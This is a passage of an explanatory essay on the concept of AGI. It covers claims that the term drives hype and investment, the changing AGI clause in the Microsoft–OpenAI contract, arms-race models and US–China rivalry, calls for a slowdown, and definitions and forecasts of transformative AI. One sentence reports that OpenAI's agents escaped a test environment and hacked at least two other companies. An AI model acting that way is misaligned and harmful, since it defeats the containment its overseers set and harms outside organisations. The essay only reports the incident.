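None of these studies tests whether AGI caused the convergence, and the timing suggests it isn't the main cause. Computer science papers were converging years before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic, and Bekkerman and colleagues find that the convergence has slowed slightly since 2021.

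Klinger and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve AGI. Once a method is ahead, it attracts the money, data, chips and trained people that keep it ahead. Work on unfashionable alternatives benefits the field, because the leading method may turn out to have serious flaws, but the researchers who do that work get little of the benefit. These incentives would remain if everyone stopped aiming at AGI. Reserving some money and computing power for the alternatives would address the problem more directly.

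## AGI, investment and the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Some critics think that the word "AGI" itself attracts money, although investment tends to follow whichever research method is ahead, whatever its backers call their goal. These critics argue that companies benefit from the lack of an agreed test, because nobody can show that a company has failed to build AGI or isn't close to it. AGI would also be so valuable that investors don't have to think it likely. If it would earn its owner $10 trillion, a 1% chance of getting it is worth $100 billion. So a company can use the promise of AGI to raise capital, and to win subsidies or lighter regulation from governments that hope to share the benefits.

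This hype argument doesn't require AGI to be impossible, since a company can hype something that it later delivers. But careful investors will pay less for a promise they can't check, so the lack of a test for AGI helps a company only if its investors are credulous or afraid of missing out. If the company's products are what impress them, the term "AGI" may have little effect on how much they invest.

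### Two versions of the hype argument

Hanna and Bender argue that "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it. In their view, the term lets people treat a program that is good only at predicting words as if it could repair social services or solve climate change. They also call it a cover for abandoning the social contract, because people who expect AGI to bring abundance see little point in working on anything else.

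Hanna and Bender cite events in 2025 as evidence that promises of AGI influence governments. They say these promises helped to motivate both Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed. At President Trump's launch of Stargate in January, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

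Neither example is conclusive. Stargate's backers had already agreed to it when Son spoke, so his speech can't have persuaded them. Four weeks after the essay appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Some of the essay's other examples don't involve AGI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested that "AI" could help with traffic and homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that "AI" would crash wages and make goods almost free. These examples support a complaint about AI hype in general, not about the term "AGI" in particular.

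The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar case in June 2025 but put more weight on public debate. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. People who promised technical fixes in the past had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but those who promise AGI can skip that step. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about data centres' energy use on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Developers can similarly excuse the flaws of current models by saying that AGI will be completely new.

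The institute also thinks that the idea of AGI protects a particular market. If AGI is always about to arrive, investors keep paying for chips and data centres, and the few companies that already control these get stronger. Governments also get an excuse to do nothing, namely that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will.

One of the institute's examples complicates the argument. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI and which the institute describes as a failure. This is good evidence that governments will pay for vague promises about intelligent machines, but hardly anyone was using the term AGI then, so the term wasn't needed to attract the funding.

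### Does the word move money?

Products, revenue and famous founders also attract investment, so showing that the word "AGI" matters would require a comparison. Researchers could take companies with similar products and revenue and check whether those that pitch AGI to investors raise more than those that don't. They could also check whether share prices rise when an executive talks about AGI without announcing anything new. Hanna and Bender and the AI Now Institute do neither. The existing evidence is mostly documents and individual cases.

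Some of the documents became public in 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI, which he co-founded, had betrayed its mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the terms that OpenAI drew up for investors in August 2018, when it had no significant product to sell. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a "post-AGI world". OpenAI was certainly using AGI to explain the investment, but this was a strange kind of hype, since in the same warning it told investors they could lose everything. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, called the arrangement a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

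Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, also had ordinary commercial motives. Its first investment, in 2019, made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the money might come back as cloud purchases. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, emailed colleagues that he feared OpenAI would eclipse Microsoft as Microsoft had once eclipsed IBM, according to GeekWire. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* reports that Microsoft also had a projected return of $92 billion. But ChatGPT didn't exist yet in April 2022, so Nadella was betting largely on products that OpenAI might build later. A promise of AGI is partly a promise of such products, so it is hard to separate the effect of the word "AGI" from the effect of the expected products.

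The best example for the hype argument may be Safe Superintelligence, which the AI Now Institute mentions only in a footnote. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024 to start the company, and by March 2025 it was worth $30 billion without having released a product. But investors may have been paying for Sutskever's record rather than his promises. He also promised superintelligence, as the company's name shows, so the promise again didn't depend on the word "AGI".

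### Executives drop the word

According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects similar remarks from other executives. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called AGI marketing "hypnosis". Dario Amodei said he had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated".

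Spending kept growing after executives disparaged the term "AGI". Two months after Altman's remark, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If investment had depended on the term, it should have started to fall, and executives would have been foolish to disparage it. The industry probably didn't need the term by late 2025, though it may have in 2018, when OpenAI had much less to show investors.

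Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also had a substitute for AGI. They said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The hype argument applies to this kind of promise, which has a date and great value but no test yet. The argument is therefore stronger against untestable promises than against the term AGI.

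Gizmodo suggested that executives were backing away from AGI because language models couldn't reach it. That explanation is much less plausible now, because models improved greatly over the following year, and by September 2026 Brockman and Huang were saying that AGI had arrived.

### The clause of 2019

The term "AGI" had financial consequences in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies made some of their rights depend on whether AGI existed, then changed the arrangement several times.

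| Version | Who would decide that AGI existed | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Any claim to the AGI itself |
| 2023 | OpenAI, apparently subject to a profit test | Reportedly, access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusivity, a share of revenue and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing |

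When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing power but didn't want to lose focus by building a product. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms with OpenAI didn't cover AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's later account of its structure, under which the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder.

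The 36-page contract became public at the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) notes that the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter says "systems". If a large group of specialised agents had met the standard together, lawyers could have argued for months over whether they were one system.

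In its public announcement of the deal, OpenAI described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. That description doesn't require autonomy, so a system could fit it and still fail the contract's test.

### The $100 billion test

A new agreement in 2023 set a financial threshold for AGI, according to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The report was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put these profits at about $100 billion.

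This seems to have been an extra condition, though people often quote it as the companies' definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. A highly profitable narrow product therefore wouldn't have been enough.

The condition was also less clear-cut than a number makes it look. It required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate the profits, not to have already earned them. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so until the money came in, someone would have had to forecast what its systems could earn.

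Reports conflict over what Microsoft stood to lose. The Decoder cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. But Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI could cut off access earlier if its board decided its AI could outsmart humans.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, also says that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on one impressive model. It's hard to see why Microsoft would worry about that if OpenAI first had to meet a $100 billion profit test. Perhaps the board's declaration and the profit test controlled different rights.

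### A panel of experts

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares but also has a stated public purpose. Negotiations with Microsoft were the main obstacle. Under the deal that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the outcome:

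- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would be exclusive only until AGI. So would Azure, its cloud service, as the place where other companies' software connects to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
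- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before OpenAI declared AGI, there would be limits on the computing power it could use.

But Microsoft's most valuable right no longer depended on AGI. Although the original clause had denied it access to AGI, Microsoft now had a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. It also held a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth some $135 billion.

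*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, or $2 billion of every $10 billion earned. If the panel had taken an extra year to reach a verdict, the delay could have cost OpenAI billions. Yet the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella didn't seem to share a definition of AGI.

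### The clause disappears

On February 27, 2026, the day it announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft hadn't changed. The statement confirmed that their contract still defined AGI and included a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, but it didn't repeat the definition.

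Exactly two months later the companies amended the contract. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

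Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and GeekWire also reports that the companies removed the clause. The announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's access to research methods, which had depended partly on the panel.

The amendment appears to settle the bet on AGI. OpenAI immediately got an end to exclusivity, which it would otherwise have gained at AGI. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer stop. Dates and a cap now limit the companies' obligations, in place of the panel's decision on AGI.

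### Why AGI made a poor trigger

The original clause was vague, and it let one party to the contract decide whether AGI had been achieved. A better definition would have solved only the first problem. If OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, Microsoft would have worried about how the board would apply even a fairly precise definition. A neutral panel can make a vague standard workable, as courts do with "reasonable care", but this panel never had to rule, so nobody knows whether it could have done so with AGI.

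Microsoft and OpenAI may have dropped the clause more because AGI's date was uncertain, or because OpenAI wanted to use other clouds, than because they couldn't agree on what AGI was. They might have dropped even a clear trigger. If the payments had been set to end when people first landed on Mars, nobody would have argued about whether that had happened, but OpenAI still couldn't have told investors how long it would owe a fifth of its revenue. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and both companies said the amendment was meant to provide certainty.

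The clause also gave executives a financial incentive to argue that AGI was or wasn't near. Nadella said that AGI as defined in the contract wouldn't arrive any time soon, and that companies claiming to have reached it were "benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but Microsoft would have lost money if OpenAI had successfully made that claim. That incentive counts against the hype argument, according to which large investors in AI will exaggerate how close AGI is.

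OpenAI had the opposite incentive until April 2026. When Brockman said in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether it had. Under the previous year's terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel. The companies would then have needed to agree on whether Astra was AGI, although there was no wider agreement on that question.

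More basically, the clause was a weak public safeguard because it was part of a private contract that Microsoft and OpenAI could change by agreement. OpenAI introduced the clause to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but the two companies weakened it in 2025 and removed it in 2026 without having to ask the people it was supposed to protect. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and neither blocked it. A clause based on a precise list of dangerous abilities would have been just as easy to remove.

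### AGI as a description

The clause's failure is much weaker evidence against AGI as a description of AI systems. Contracts often replace a real but vague condition with one that is easier to check. A builder and a client might agree to treat a house as finished when an architect signs a certificate, even though that isn't what "finished" means. The $100 billion test was a similar substitute. It protected the investors' returns, and we can infer little from it about what OpenAI's researchers thought they were building.

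People with billions of dollars at stake will also argue about borderline cases of almost any word. Insurers and farmers can disagree about whether a storm was "severe", so some policies pay out when rainfall passes a stated level, but the word is still useful to meteorologists.

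## AGI and the idea of an arms race

The AGI clause bound only two companies, but a race to build AGI could endanger everyone. Some critics think the concept encourages such a race because it suggests that there is a finish line and that whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin describes the reasoning in Washington that if the first country to reach AGI wins for good, the only rational policy seems to be to go as fast as possible while denying chips to China.

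### What a finish line does to safety

Suppose two equally advanced laboratories are competing, and one is considering a delay for safety work. The first to finish takes a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If the delay cuts the lab's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, the lab loses 30 on average. Now suppose there is no finish line, and the labs share the benefits according to how good their systems are. If the same delay cuts the lab's share from 50 to 47, it loses only 3. A lab that expected the safety work to prevent accident losses of 10 would do the work only in the second case.

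If a lab believes that reaching AGI first wins the race, it will skip the same safety work whether or not that belief is true. So the concept of AGI could encourage a race even if nothing special happens when AI reaches that level.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
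- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

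*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

In this model, anyone who believes the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others would set *e* close to 1. With two teams, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to a half, even though the technology is the same. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this reasoning to its extreme by describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

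Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a finish line, so it is not evidence that one exists. It also implies that a precise public measure of progress towards AGI could make disaster more likely, because when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With two teams and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But rivals who want to slow down together also need to know what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

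### Whether the advantage would last

Nick Bostrom, one of the model's inventors, later coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a technological lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". People who favour racing seldom use the term, according to the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Amodei, for instance, uses the phrase "robust military superiority" instead.

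The writer Dan Wang doubts that any such advantage would last. In a passage that the Lowy Institute published, he expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs build superintelligence, and points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If he is right, coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first, and the loss from a delay is closer to 3 than to 30.

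Even if each delay loses only a little, the losses add up. Another forum post, *China won't win the AI race*, suggests that many governments and investors expect gradual economic, military and industrial gains from AI, and that these gains can look like even more reason to race. Someone who gives up the idea of a finish line may therefore become more willing to accept any one delay but still want to move fast overall.

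### Race talk in Washington

Politicians were talking about an AI race before AGI became the goal. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) recounts. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. The dangers they considered included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

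Sam Altman was an early source of the idea of an AGI arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission treated AGI as something a country could acquire, but set two different standards for it. AGI would be "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and it would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard without meeting the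 second, so the people running the programme might have disagreed about when they had finished.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect similar statements in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has argued that copyright rules would hurt America's chances in the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival" is at stake.

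Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and that many who warn about China stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund that profits from the AI build-out, but he may still believe what he wrote.

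### What China is aiming at

The strongest evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is in Chinese policy documents. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The plan is about spreading AI across industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer also found no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

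AGI does appear in Chinese policy, however. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean a system that matches people at everything, or just one that is useful in many industries. A count of AGI mentions in translated documents could therefore be too high or too low.

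Chinese companies are more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body.

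It isn't clear how far these choices reflect China's preferences rather than its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. With more of both, they might choose differently. A government could also keep a military project out of its published plans, though the data centres would be hard to hide.

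Much of the published case also comes from overlapping groups of authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China wasn't racing to AGI, and Transformer's article draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar judgement in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That judgement could change, because a policy of diffusion today doesn't commit China to one in 2028.

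### Rivalry without AGI

One reply to critics of the concept is that countries and companies would compete over AI whatever they called it, because they want to sell chips, win customers and build better weapons. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition, a form of narrow AI, would let Chinese companies get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that when Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 against saddling developers with "European-style regulations", he spoke of beating China in "the AI race", and his argument didn't depend on AGI. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), Britain's technology secretary called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and said that Britain was "in a race for the future".

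Material rivalry can also escalate by itself. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls push China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan, which raises tensions further. A delay can also be expensive even without a finish line. Customers can switch models easily, so a lab that falls three months behind may lose far more than 3% of its sales.

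The change of government in Washington in 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of whether the race depends on the idea of AGI. Under President Biden, concern that China might reach AGI first helped to motivate strict controls on selling it advanced chips. President Trump's advisers were more sceptical of AGI. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But the administration still saw itself as in a race, and its 2025 plan for AI says that it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world running on American technology.

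The United States changed how it tried to win. Selling chips to China is reckless if the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, but it may help if the winner is the country whose technology most people use. By September 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China and to take 15% of the revenue, which Amodei called "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). So the concept of AGI may have influenced how the United States competes more than whether it does. But the two administrations also listened to different companies, and chipmakers had their own reasons to want the controls loosened.

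### The same idea as a reason to slow down

Belief in a dangerous threshold can also lead people to want restraint. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of AGI seriously and argue against racing to it because the stakes are so high. They warn that at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also start a war, since each side would be unsure how strong the other was and might fear falling behind for good. And people could lose control of the resulting systems, in which case neither side would win.

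A few writers on security draw the opposite lesson. Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the race or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is, getting through it quickly might be safer. That argument works only if both sides would agree on when AGI had been reached, and the dispute over Astra suggests that they might not.

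The main appeals for restraint in 2026 mostly avoided the term "AGI". On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The full text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It names "automating AI research" as the danger point and says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

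Several signatories were blunter when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and concluded that the racers must coordinate to slow down, so describing AI development as a race doesn't always make people want to go faster.

The announcement of the UK's proposed Manchester Compact, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention AGI either. It warns of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that AI must serve the public good.

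Other proposals use the term "superintelligence". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for an international deal to avoid a "dangerous race to superintelligence" by spreading its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. More than 50,000 people had signed a separate open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

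All these texts rely on the idea of a threshold that would be dangerous to rush across. That supports the defenders of such thresholds more than the defenders of AGI, because the texts could describe the danger without the concept of AGI. Events may also have done more than concepts to win support for a slowdown. A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

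### Separating the framing from the incentives

Some critics go further and say that talk of a race could create one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises essays from Cambridge University that make this claim. If the claim is right, China should have moved towards a state-led push for AGI as American talk of a race grew. Transformer found no such push in May 2026, about 18 months after the commission called for a Manhattan Project. This is weak evidence against the claim, because governments can take years to respond and a chip shortage could have hidden the effect.

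An experiment could test the framing more directly by giving officials a briefing about two rival laboratories and asking how long a delay for safety they would accept. Half would read that the laboratories are "racing to AGI" and half that they are "improving their models". Within each half, some would read that a delay costs ten times as much as the others are told. If the answers depended heavily on the cost and hardly at all on the wording, critics would have little reason to object to the word "AGI".

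Officials may behave differently when real money and weapons are involved, so evidence from the AI companies themselves would be better. Researchers would need to know how many weeks each company spent on safety tests before each release. They could then check whether testing got shorter when a rival had just released a strong model, or when the company's leaders were talking most about AGI. Companies that changed how they talked about AGI while facing the same rivals would be especially informative. If their testing time stayed the same, the pressure to shorten testing probably came from the rivals.

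## Transformative AI and other definitions by impact

People on both sides of the argument about racing to build AGI care about it mainly because of how it might affect economies, armies and human control. Some have therefore proposed defining the AI that matters by its effects, without specifying which abilities would produce them. The best-known such term is *transformative AI*.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

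Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while deciding what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, should fund. Open Philanthropy judges causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, so he asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history.

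Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Any one of these would count:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that eventually gets most of the credit for such a transition
- AI that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, unaided and for about what people cost
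- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Only the second item is purely about ability, so it is the only one a tester could check without waiting to see the AI's effects on the world. The concept of transformative AI therefore mixed abilities and effects from the start. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

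He preferred the term "transformative AI" to "AGI" because a system might transform society while lacking many human abilities. For example, an AI that could only read papers, generate hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His argument relied much less on the opposite case, a general system that changes little. He thought AGI would probably, though not definitely, be transformative.

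A broader target is also easier to predict with confidence. If every human-level system is transformative, transformative AI can't be less likely than human-level AI. In the survey that Karnofsky found most useful, researchers on average gave AI a 10% chance of matching a typical human in most professions by 2034. He seriously doubted such surveys and relied more on long discussions with technical advisers, including Dario Amodei. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%.

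### Three levels

The word "transformative" soon became ambiguous too. Deloitte wrote about how AI was transforming finance, and the White House about how it was transforming American life. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining that it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split transformative AI into three levels. All three require the potential for *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no group could undo, however motivated. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

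| Level | Change that the AI could cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | All that, plus radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

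The middle level is useful because it covers AI that would matter as much as electricity. Such AI wouldn't meet Karnofsky's first definition, but governments would still want to prepare for it. The middle level also shows that one dispute is partly about wording. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity a "normal" technology, so they could expect the same future as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but describe it in opposite terms.

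The other two levels have problems. Irreversibility is a poor guide to importance. One of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which people have been stuck with for nearly 140 years but which hardly transformed society. At the top level, no single technology clearly caused either revolution, and historians still disagree about how much the steam engine mattered. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is a cluster of technologies, but then it could be just as hard to say how much AI contributed to a future transition.

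### Cotra's forecast

To forecast transformative AI, someone had to turn a change in civilisation into a quantity. Ajeya Cotra did this in a draft report in 2020, when she asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when developers would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how the method worked:

1. *Computation needed.* Nobody knew this, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she kept back 10% of the weight for the possibility that all these guesses were much too low.
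2. *Computation available.* She projected how fast spending would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would make training more efficient.
3. *Date.* She then compared the two to find how likely it was that developers would have enough computation by each year.

Her median date fell in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a transformative model needs a trillion times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as developers had in 2020. If the supply grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, roughly what Cotra expected, developers need about 22 years to reach that amount. At the actual growth rate, a factor of 10.7, they need about 12.

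The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She assumed only about 30%, partly because the classifier researchers had a narrow, well-defined target. The real figure was about 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. John Crox put newer growth rates into a successor to her model and got a date of about 2030.

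Transformative AI was originally defined by its impact, but Cotra needed to specify abilities to forecast it. Her calculation was about training a model with those abilities, and it didn't include how quickly companies would adopt the model or whether governments would allow it. Karnofsky also replaced the impact with an ability in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of her report for general readers. He focuses there on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

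### Forecasts of nearer milestones

Forecasters have since turned to more specific milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses one called the *Automated Coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update.

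The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knew how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 times normal speed to twice normal speed is one doubling, and going from twice to three times normal speed is another.

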